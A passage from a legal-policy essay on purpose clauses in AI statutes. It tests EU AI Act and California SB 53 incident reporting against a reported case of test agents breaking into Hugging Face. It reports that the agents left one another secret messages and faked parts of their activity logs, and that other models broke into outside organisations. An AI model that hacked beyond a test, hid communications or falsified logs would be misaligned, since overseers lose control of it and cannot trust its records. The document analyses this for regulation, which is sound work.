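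A company could argue that the breach does not fit the definition, for three reasons. The most obvious is that it may not have caused any of these harms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the definition covers only risks that have materialised, even though the rest of the law is about risk, so a near miss is not a serious incident, however alarming it is.

The company could also point out that the definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. He concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, since the unreleased model was in an internal test.

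#### A purposive reading

The mismatch between systems and models is fairly easy to resolve. OpenAI's agents were models connected to tools, so "AI system" describes them well. A court would also be reluctant to adopt a reading under which a duty on model providers applied to very little.

The testing exemption is harder. Under Recital 25, the AI Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. An attack on an outside company does little for either aim, so a court could treat the test as exempt but not the break-in that followed. Recital 115 supports this reading, because it says a provider should report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. A Commission official has similarly taken the view that the law can apply if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews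 report.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data about a system, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach Hugging Face, so this exception is of limited use.

A simpler argument does not depend on purpose. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. The exemption applies only before a model goes on the market, so it would not cover later tests of Sol. OpenAI can reply that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, and the argument would not apply to a future test that involved only unreleased models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the law as a whole in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

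The list of harms remains the main obstacle. A court could treat the compromise of a company's servers as serious harm to property, especially if it gave weight to Recital 110's concern with loss of control. If the agents had opened files containing personal data, the company might also have breached privacy law. But if a model escaped, copied itself to an empty server and damaged nothing, the event would be hard to fit into any of the four harms, even though it is close to what Recital 110 describes. A court that still called it a serious incident would risk breaking the rule that a recital cannot contradict an article.

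#### What the Commission's guidance adds

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and does not deal with Article 55. The Code of Practice gives the most detailed instructions for general-purpose models. The code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for several kinds of serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, not only after release (act legal). The code therefore comes closer to the purposive reading than the AI Act's definition does.

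Neither the code nor guidance can expand the legal duty, because only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of EU law. But guidance restricts the Commission. In Dansk Rørindustri (2005), the Court held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in a way that breaches equal treatment or people's legitimate expectations. If the Commission announced that escapes during testing were not reportable, it would have trouble fining a company that relied on the announcement. An announcement that they were reportable would warn companies, but they could still dispute that interpretation in court.

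So far the Commission has asked questions but has not declared a breach of the law. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

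OpenAI's other filings do not settle the matter. It submitted an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, although nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

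### Less room in California

SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against each of them.

| A developer must report | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the act's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage |
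| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the fourth category leaves room for a purposive argument. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence for deception became stronger in August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the research organisation METR reported that month that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but probably not deception of OpenAI.

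Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the damage was so far from mass casualties. But the legislature explained in finding (m) that reports let the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and section 5 of the act instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". With that purpose in mind, a court could read "demonstrates" to include evidence that a model can escape and attack, even if this particular attack did little damage.

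No finding can remove the injury requirement from the other categories. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, amendments limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The act's definition for whistleblowers is broader and includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that damages property. A court would be unlikely to read property damage into the reporting duty, because the legislature included it in the whistleblower chapter but not in the reporting chapter.

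Officials have used the law's purpose to support a narrow reading. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why an autonomous attack by escaped agents should go unreported to the state. Under Yamaha, a court would consider the office's view but would not have to accept it. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, has announced his own investigation.

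#### Proposed amendments

OpenAI itself has called for the SB 53 framework to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports. Arnold and Llerena offer more specific changes:

- Companies should report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody suffers harm.
- Other reportable events should include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security.
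- An agency should have narrow power to refine these categories by rule and to investigate after a report.

Their argument rests on the purpose of incident reporting. The state needs incident reports to find out how dangerous an event was, so a company should not have to prove the danger before its duty to report begins. They would limit the burden of this broad duty by allowing later or periodic reports for less urgent events.

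The annual review in section 22757.14 of SB 53 covers only the three definitions of frontier models and developers, although Governor Newsom's office has defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so the Department of Technology could fully follow its instructions every year without considering whether the reporting duty works.

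### The fair-notice objection

A company that fails to report an incident under SB 53 can be penalized up to $1 million, and EU fines can be far larger. The company may reasonably object that it read the definition, found no injury or other listed harm, and could not have known that a regulator would extend the reporting duty by citing a recital or a finding.

Courts take this objection seriously. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside decisions against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on brief indecency after the programmes aired. In Könecke (1984), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis".

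Courts can more safely use a statute's purpose to narrow a penal provision than to broaden it. In Yates v. United States (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Congress had passed the law after financial scandals in which people shredded records. Four justices relied partly on that background to limit the phrase to objects that record or preserve information, and Justice Alito agreed with the result on narrower grounds. An AI company can likewise cite a narrow purpose clause to limit a penal provision, so careless wording about "misuse" might help the company more than a broad reference to catastrophe would help a prosecutor.

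The objection is weaker if the regulator announces its interpretation before anyone is at risk of a penalty. The AI Office could announce in published guidance that it considers escapes from testing reportable, give companies time to adjust, and fine only those that fail to report later incidents. Frontier developers are few and have lawyers who read such guidance, so they could not claim surprise, though they could still challenge it.

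A regulator cannot make a reading valid by announcing it in advance if the statute's words do not allow it. Advance notice might be enough for the EU's "serious harm to property" and perhaps for the fourth category in SB 53. But if a California official announced that "bodily injury" included a stolen password, the announcement would not create a legal duty.

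## Arguments for and against naming catastrophic risk

Most of the arguments about naming catastrophic risk in an AI statute date from the fight over California's SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. That bill imposed demanding duties, such as keeping the ability to shut a model down. A finding or purpose clause imposes no duty, so some of the critics' objections are much weaker against it, though a few are stronger because they concern what a legislature commits itself to in writing.

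### Why only a few companies

People will ask why a law regulates a handful of companies and leaves thousands alone. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, explained that his bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train because those had the greatest potential for harm as well as benefit. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, likewise defended the bill as burdening very few companies to avoid potentially huge harm. Both arguments depend on the size of the danger. A legislature worried about biased hiring software would have little reason to exempt small companies, whose software can discriminate just as badly.

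Opponents of California's SB 1047 thought it regulated the wrong people. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that restricting the release of models burdens companies that make useful tools, and the public that uses them, to stop a small number of criminals. Two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), preferred federal controls on the physical equipment needed to make a weapon. They pointed out that anyone in California could download a model released openly in another state.

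These are good reasons to control laboratory equipment as well. They don't show that developers should have no duties, because a criminal penalty for misuse comes too late for the victims of a mass attack, and a developer can test a model before anyone else has it. If a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no one to punish for misuse. A finding about catastrophic risk can therefore justify singling out a few developers, but it should explain what they can do about the danger as well as how large it is. Such a finding doesn't justify a badly chosen threshold. Newsom accepted that a catastrophe was possible and still vetoed SB 1047, partly because of how the bill selected the models it covered.

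### Guidance for cases nobody foresaw

Stack wants enacted purposes to guide judges, and Arnold and Bernardo want an enacted purpose to guide the agency that updates the definition of a frontier model. This guidance matters more if the legislature is slow to amend its laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in 2025 that changing a federal law can take years even when people generally agree it needs changing.

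Suppose a 2027 statute requires developers to report "dangerous capabilities" without defining the phrase. In 2031 a company finds that its model can corrupt the satellite timing signals that power grids and banks rely on, a possibility nobody mentioned at the 2027 hearings. If the statute's purpose is "to prevent mass casualties and comparable harm from advanced AI", a court has a good reason to require a report. A purpose of "promoting safe and trustworthy AI" would help less because, like section 1 of the UK's Online Safety Act, it does not separate large dangers from small ones.

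If the purpose were "to prevent engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids", the company could argue that satellites are neither. Naming a danger can narrow a law, as a number in a finding did in Sutton. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to prepare for impacts nobody can foresee instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". This is another reason for caution, because a list of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe is a prediction of the kind they distrust, though they were not discussing findings.

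The objection is sound against listing causes but much weaker against naming the scale of the harm, since "mass casualties" does not specify a cause. Leaving catastrophe out is also risky, because if the findings mention only discrimination and fraud, a company could cite Cline to argue that the legislature was not thinking about weapons.

### The public and other governments

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models, and described many AI risks as inherently international. Supporters of naming catastrophic risk can argue that a government which also names it in its own law shows other governments that it was serious when it signed.

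Events since then give this argument little support. Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, but neither mentioned catastrophe in the purposes of its AI law. The summits also changed emphasis. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, quotes a journalist's account that organisers of the 2025 Paris summit mostly left talks about AI takeover to unofficial side events. A statute is more durable than a summit declaration, but a government may still try to delete a purpose it finds awkward, as New Zealand's did. When New York and Illinois followed California, they copied its definition of catastrophic risk more faithfully than its findings, so other legislatures may also pay more attention to a workable definition than to a statement of concern.

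The case for naming catastrophic risk is stronger domestically. Bullock describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The powers were not designed for AI models, the company had no hearing, and online commentators could only speculate about the administration's motives. Bullock concluded that Congress should pass a law on the national security risks of advanced AI.

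A proper procedure would have helped Anthropic more than a purpose clause. But a stated purpose, such as "to prevent mass casualties from frontier models", would have given the public a standard for judging the decision.

### What "speculative" means

The most common objection to naming catastrophic risk is that the risk may be imaginary. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren told Wiener that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Wiener replied that he was worried about new pathogens, and about cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and that existential risk was not the bill's focus. Lessig added that nobody claimed such a disaster had already happened and that the bill was meant to prevent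 one.

In May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but potentially catastrophic or even existential. It borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report to describe the problem this poses for legislatures. If a legislature acts on limited evidence, its measures may prove useless, but if it waits for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

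Narayanan and Kapoor give "speculative" a more exact meaning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. One of their examples is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a chance of up to about 3% of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations soon reduced that almost to nothing. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. They consider it speculative that an AI system might destroy humanity by single-mindedly pursuing a badly chosen goal. They also object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from.

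*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes this distinction. The group notes that estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary widely. The middle half of forecasts on the website Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group also recalls that in early March 2020 some people thought a global COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. It concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but argues that a government unsure about a danger should not act as if it were certain of being safe.

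The asteroid example supports naming catastrophic risk, perhaps more than Narayanan and Kapoor intended, because astronomers responded to a speculative risk by observing it more closely. A law that makes developers report incidents and publish test results does much the same, and Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing among the policies that both sides of the debate support. Calling a risk speculative is a strong objection to banning a model but a weak one to naming that risk as a law's reason for collecting information.

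### The evidence by 2026

Evidence has grown since the 2024 letters, and cyberattack is now the least speculative of the three dangers usually named. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which showed that such attacks were no longer confined to simulations.

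The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. The Assembly's 2025 paper describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialist training used chatbots. Within an hour they had the names of four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and advice on how to obtain and spread them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine, and no one tested whether they could have carried out the laboratory work.

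In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. One group could use language models, and the other could use the internet but not language models. Only 5.2% of the first group and 6.6% of the second completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference easily explained by chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other.

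The trial found no clear benefit, but it could have missed one because very few people in either group finished. Even a doubling of the success rate would probably have gone undetected. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

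The trial also involved only novices. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached the company's own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product and has reasons both to advertise its power and to play down its danger. Still, the two judgments are consistent with the trial, because a model may be of real use to a trained team while doing little for novices.

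The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had more than 100 expert contributors. It records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. According to the report, current systems showed early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control but were not capable enough to cause it, and experts still disagreed widely about how likely it was. Loss of control on a catastrophic scale therefore remains speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to dismiss, but the agents involved were pursuing test answers and did not permanently escape human control.

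### From a capability to a catastrophe

None of this evidence gives the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a pandemic virus, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. A model that doubles each person's chance raises this yearly chance to about 2%. But if only one person a year tries, the same model raises it from 0.01% to 0.02%.

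A laboratory trial can estimate the doubling, but not how many people would try or how often they would be caught ordering materials. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize these later steps because governments can act on them directly, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. With cyberattacks, too, a test may show that a model can take over a network, but not how often anyone will use it against a hospital or whether the hospital will have fixed the flaw by then.

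A legislature could use published tests to support a finding about capability, such as "Some models can carry out long cyberattacks with little human help." It could not support a finding that "AI will probably cause mass casualties," because no existing evidence can establish that probability. The critics of 2024 were right to object to findings about probability, but their objection to findings about capability has become much weaker, at least for cyberattacks.

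### Attention to present harms

Lofgren also accused SB 1047 of largely ignoring demonstrable problems, including misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California made a similar complaint to Newsom, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024). The complaint has force because some AI systems already do serious damage in ordinary ways. The Assembly's paper notes that hundreds of American hospitals used a tool that missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In Toronto, officials relied on software to predict bacteria levels at public beaches, and the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. A legislature that concentrates on risks such as engineered pandemics may never address failures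 like these.

Lessig compared this to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it doesn't deal with floods. The comparison works only if the legislature has time for both bills, as California's seems to have had. Wiener counted more than 50 AI bills in the 2024 session, about 30 of them still pending that August, and listed nine on subjects such as election deepfakes, child sexual abuse images and automated decisions. Newsom signed several of them in September, including SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content, and vetoed SB 1047 at the end of the month. The bill on automated decisions failed, with no obvious sign that SB 1047 was the cause. The following year, the Assembly committee's paper discussed automated decisions and frontier models together, in that order.

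#### An experiment on distraction

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks.

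Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern throughout. If distraction works as proponents of the distraction argument fear, the headlines should have reduced concern about immediate harms.

The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but a legislature has limited time to divide among subjects. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but a committee that spends a morning on pathogens has one morning fewer for hiring software, and its staff can write only so many bills. The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments could not measure the effects of years of campaigning. Testing for distraction in legislatures would require comparing how much hearing time and how many laws each subject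 received before and after catastrophic risk became prominent. California in 2024 is encouraging, but it is only one case and does not provide that comparison.

Distraction may be more likely at the regulator, once the law has passed. If a statute's findings dwell on catastrophe but it makes one agency responsible for both catastrophe and discrimination, the agency could reasonably hire more weapons experts than civil rights lawyers. The EU's Code of Practice already gives discrimination less prominence than weapons and cyberattacks. Distraction is less likely under a statute like SB 53, which deals only with frontier models and leaves discrimination to other laws.

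### Contested science in a statute

Lofgren and Eshoo warned that experts disagreed about the scope, categories and definitions of AI safety. For example, they cited claims about "emergent" capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets credit only for an entirely correct sum, its score may stay at zero for years and then leap, but the same model improves gradually if it gets partial credit for each correct digit.

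Lofgren and Eshoo overstated this a little by calling it a debunking, but it illustrates their point well. If a legislature had enacted a finding in 2022 that dangerous abilities "emerge suddenly and without warning", a developer could have challenged it the next year. Both sides of the scientific dispute could have accepted a finding that new models "may have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked".

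Wiener answered a similar complaint about testing standards by pointing out that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards would never act. His bill referred to outside standards that could improve over time. That approach works well for a duty, but a finding stays the same until the legislature amends it.

New findings can also make a reassuring statement obsolete. If California had enacted its committee's description of the risk as "speculative and remote" in 2025, a developer resisting an investigation in 2026 could have quoted it, even after the developer's own models had begun to break into other companies. So this objection applies to any scientific claim in a statute, whether it makes AI sound dangerous or safe. It is strongest against theories of how models behave and weak against a dated record of what a named test found, because that record stays accurate even if later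 tests find something else.

### Overreach

Governments have often responded to new technology by claiming more power than they needed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information over the internet. Congress later passed a narrower version. Officials also restricted the export of encryption software, which later made online banking and shopping possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

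They expect AI to create the same temptation. If a government tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, freely downloadable models will catch up within months, so it will have to restrict those too, and then perhaps require a licence for every release. They therefore prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks, for example by helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. At each stage of restriction, an official who wanted to go further could cite a finding that AI threatens mass casualties.

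Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project replies that laws against AI bias might fail the same test, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard bias as a serious risk. This reply shows that the principle is hard to apply consistently, but it does not remove the danger of overreach.

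A better reply uses Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria for an extraordinary intervention: whether it restricts people because of a harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal government. A statute passed after public hearings and a vote does well on the third criterion, while the Fable 5 decision did badly. Officials made that decision without any finding of catastrophic risk from Congress, so leaving catastrophe out of a statute would not have stopped them.

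Whether a finding invites overreach depends mostly on the powers the statute grants. If an agency may "take any measure it considers necessary", a finding about mass deaths would make almost any measure look proportionate. An agency that may only collect reports and publish summaries cannot use the finding to impose a ban. A finding can also introduce the policy Kapoor and Narayanan want, as a law that paid for better DNA screening and hospital cybersecurity could name the same dangers without restricting any model.

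### Well-drafted duties

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel generally considers findings unnecessary, and Illinois left them out of its frontier AI law. If section 4 of the Lake Boat Rental Act had required a life jacket "for each person aboard, including the rower", the two friends would have had no dispute and no need for the purpose clause.

This is the hardest objection to answer, because an operative provision is nearly always the better place to address a problem that drafters foresee. A developer learns far more from a definition with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries than from a finding that AI may be catastrophic. But drafters can't foresee every problem. California's legislature had a vetoed bill, an expert report and two years of debate to draw on when it wrote SB 53, yet within a year of the law taking effect, lawyers were unsure whether the Hugging Face breach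 was reportable. Courts will need the findings less often if the duties are well drafted, but no legislature can know in advance which of its duties will fail.

Leaving the reasons for a law unstated also has a political advantage. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular rule if nobody insists on writing down the reason. The draft Great American AI Act may be an example. According to Bullock, Obernolte had long wanted a federal law to override state AI laws, while Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Mythos had persuaded her to support the draft. They could agree on reporting and audits for different reasons. A finding on catastrophic risk would have given them one more thing to negotiate, and if it had prevented an agreement, the reporting and audit duties would have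 been lost too.

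## Drafting the clause and testing it

Professional drafters mostly advise legislators to leave findings and purposes out of statutes. According to Shobe, the drafting manuals of the US House and Senate discourage such text and recommend putting it in a committee report instead. A committee report has room for the evidence and its sources, and legislators don't have to amend the statute when the evidence changes. Stephen Laws (2009), who then headed the UK government's drafting office, cited its lawyers' doctrine that unnecessary material in a statute "tends to turn septic".

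### Whether to have a clause at all

In a House of Lords exchange in Hansard (1997), the British minister Lord McIntosh explained the risks of including a purpose clause. If the clause has legal effect and covers the same matters as the detailed provisions, the two may conflict, or appear to. A court may also give the clause legal effect that the government did not intend. McIntosh thought that for every purpose clause that worked, there were probably several that did not.

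He was relying partly on the 1975 report of Lord Renton's committee, which recommended using purpose clauses "selectively and with caution". Renton, who was in the chamber, considered this perhaps the most useful recommendation his committee had made. Ten weeks later, in a debate recorded in Hansard (1998), he asked the government to include such clauses whenever they would make Parliament's intention clear. He complained that readers had to infer the intention behind some laws from "a mass of detail".

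McIntosh and Renton disagreed mainly about how much to leave to judges. McIntosh believed that most people wanted precise laws that gave Parliament the last word. That is a good argument for writing a threshold into an AI statute, but judges will still have to interpret the words it leaves undefined, and they will do it better if they know the statute's aim.

In the same exchange, Lord Lester praised section 1 of the Arbitration Act 1996 as a rare and outstanding purpose clause. The section sets out three principles, including that people should be free to agree how to resolve their disputes. It also requires readers to interpret the provisions that follow in line with those principles, which makes clear that Parliament meant them to have legal effect.

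If a legislature only wants to inform readers, an overview is safer than a purpose clause. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), written for the lawyers who draft UK government bills, contrasts a purpose clause with an overview, which summarises a law to help people find their way around it. The main risk of an overview is that a court will give it an unintended effect, so the drafter should make it accurate and make clear that it is only a guide. An AI bill might begin: "This Part deals with incidents involving AI models. This section is only a guide to the sections that follow."

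Legislators have their own reasons for ignoring the drafters' advice. Members of Congress usually deal with bills at a general level, and Shobe suggests that they may be most likely to read the findings and purposes, because these come first and are in plain language. Political staff write the findings and purposes, while nonpartisan lawyers often write the technical provisions. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel asks any member who wants findings or purposes to send it a draft. Having different people write the two parts makes a mismatch more likely, so somebody should compare them line by line before the member introduces the bill.

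A purpose clause can also be useful before the bill becomes law. The New Zealand guidance *Designing purpose provisions and statements of principle* recommends writing it early, because the attempt may expose disagreements about the policy and drafters can then check each provision against it. The UK's Legal Aid Bill of 1987 missed that benefit because its purpose clause was added at third reading, according to Erskine May, when the other clauses already existed. The New Zealand guidance advises particular care when adding a purpose clause to existing legislation, since it is very hard to describe everything the provisions are for.

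The sponsor of an AI bill should be able to point to a word or power in the bill that the purpose clause is meant to affect. If there isn't one, an overview or a committee report is enough instead of a purpose clause.

### Choosing the form and the words

Facts belong in findings and aims belong in a purpose clause, because the facts about AI may change within months while the aim stays the same. A preamble before the enacting words is a poor choice in the United States, where it does not become part of the law. EU drafters have less to decide, because the *Joint Practical Guide* has them put their reasons in recitals.

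In an American bill that amends an older statute, the phrase "this Act" can refer to the wrong law. The House Office distinguishes text "inside the quotes", which the bill inserts into the older statute, from the rest of the bill, which stands alone. Inside the quotes, "this Act" means the older statute. Suppose a bill adds a chapter on AI to a general consumer protection act, and the new chapter begins, "The purpose of this Act is to reduce the risk of mass casualties." That sentence gives the purpose to the whole consumer protection act, including its rules on used cars, so the chapter should say "this chapter" instead.

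#### Naming the risk

If the legislature decides to name catastrophic risk, plain words are best. Rob Walsh, a Canadian parliamentary lawyer, told a House of Commons committee that a "whereas" can guide the reading of later provisions, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. But he added that judges have to interpret the "whereas" too, and may not read it as the drafters would like. Few judges would struggle with "mass casualties", but "existential" or "unacceptable" risk would give them a second phrase to interpret besides the one in dispute. If the legislature is also concerned about global-scale risk, it should add "in any country", because American courts presume that a statute concerns domestic matters unless it indicates otherwise.

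#### Lists and numbers

An open list suits a purpose clause because the clause carries no penalty, but a duty enforced by large fines needs a closed list, or something close to one, so that companies know what to do. The House Office considers "includes, but is not limited to" redundant, since "includes" already leaves a list open, and warns that the longer phrase can cause problems elsewhere in the statute. If the purpose clause refers to "harms including, but not limited to, mass casualties", and a later section provides that "safeguards include passwords and audits", a developer could argue that the legislature meant the list of safeguards to be closed because it omitted "but not limited to" there.

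Numbers should appear only in the definitions. After Sutton, a drafter has to expect that a court may treat a figure in a finding as a limit on the whole law. If a figure appears in both the definition and the purpose clause, the two can also stop matching, for instance if the legislature lowers the threshold in the definition from 50 injuries to 25 and forgets to update the purpose clause.

A defined term can bring a numerical threshold into the purpose clause without anyone noticing. If a statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and its purpose is "to reduce catastrophic risk", then a regulator with power to act "for the purposes of this Act" may have no power over smaller risks. An undefined phrase such as "mass casualties" avoids this.

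The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel points out that the ordinary meaning of a defined term can influence how people interpret its definition. For example, a judge who is unsure whether an accident with 51 serious injuries fits every part of a definition may be more reluctant to call it a "catastrophic incident" than a "major incident".

#### Several aims

A purpose clause is simplest with one aim, but legislators often want more. New Zealand's Financial Markets Conduct Act 2013 has two main purposes: to promote confident and informed participation in financial markets, and to make those markets fair, efficient and transparent. Its additional purposes include avoiding unnecessary compliance costs and promoting innovation. The headings suggest that the main purposes rank higher, but they don't specify what to do when a main purpose conflicts with an additional one. The order of a list is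 usually an even weaker guide to priority. The New Zealand guidance makes this point about statements of principle, and a court would probably take the same view of purposes, so that listing safety before innovation would not rank it higher.

An express rule solves the problem but needs some moderation. If an AI statute provides only that "safety prevails", a campaign group could argue that the regulator must require a $100 million test to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Wording such as "The Agency shall give greater weight to safety" leaves room for judgment, as do qualifiers such as "so far as is reasonably practicable".

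#### A link to the powers

A purpose clause has the most effect when an operative provision refers to it. The example in the New Zealand guidance is section 557 of the Financial Markets Conduct Act, which ties decisions under the act to its stated purposes. The clause that Arnold and Bernardo proposed for updating the definition of a frontier model would work similarly.

If the purpose is vague, the power is then vague too. A regulator that may act whenever doing so would "promote safety" can do almost anything related to AI, and people who dislike its decisions can challenge almost any of them. The New Zealand guidance suggests reducing the risk of challenges by leaving the judgment to the official, with words such as "if satisfied that". This protects the regulator from lawsuits but makes its powers less predictable for companies.

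### Three versions for an invented statute

The Frontier Model Incidents Act is fictional. Its versions differ only in the purpose clause in section 2.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Section 3, definition | "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model that a developer trained using more than 10^26 operations, or that the Agency has designated under section 6. |
| Section 3, definition | "Major incident" means a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. |
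| Section 4, duty | A developer shall report a major incident involving its frontier model to the Agency within 72 hours of discovering it. |
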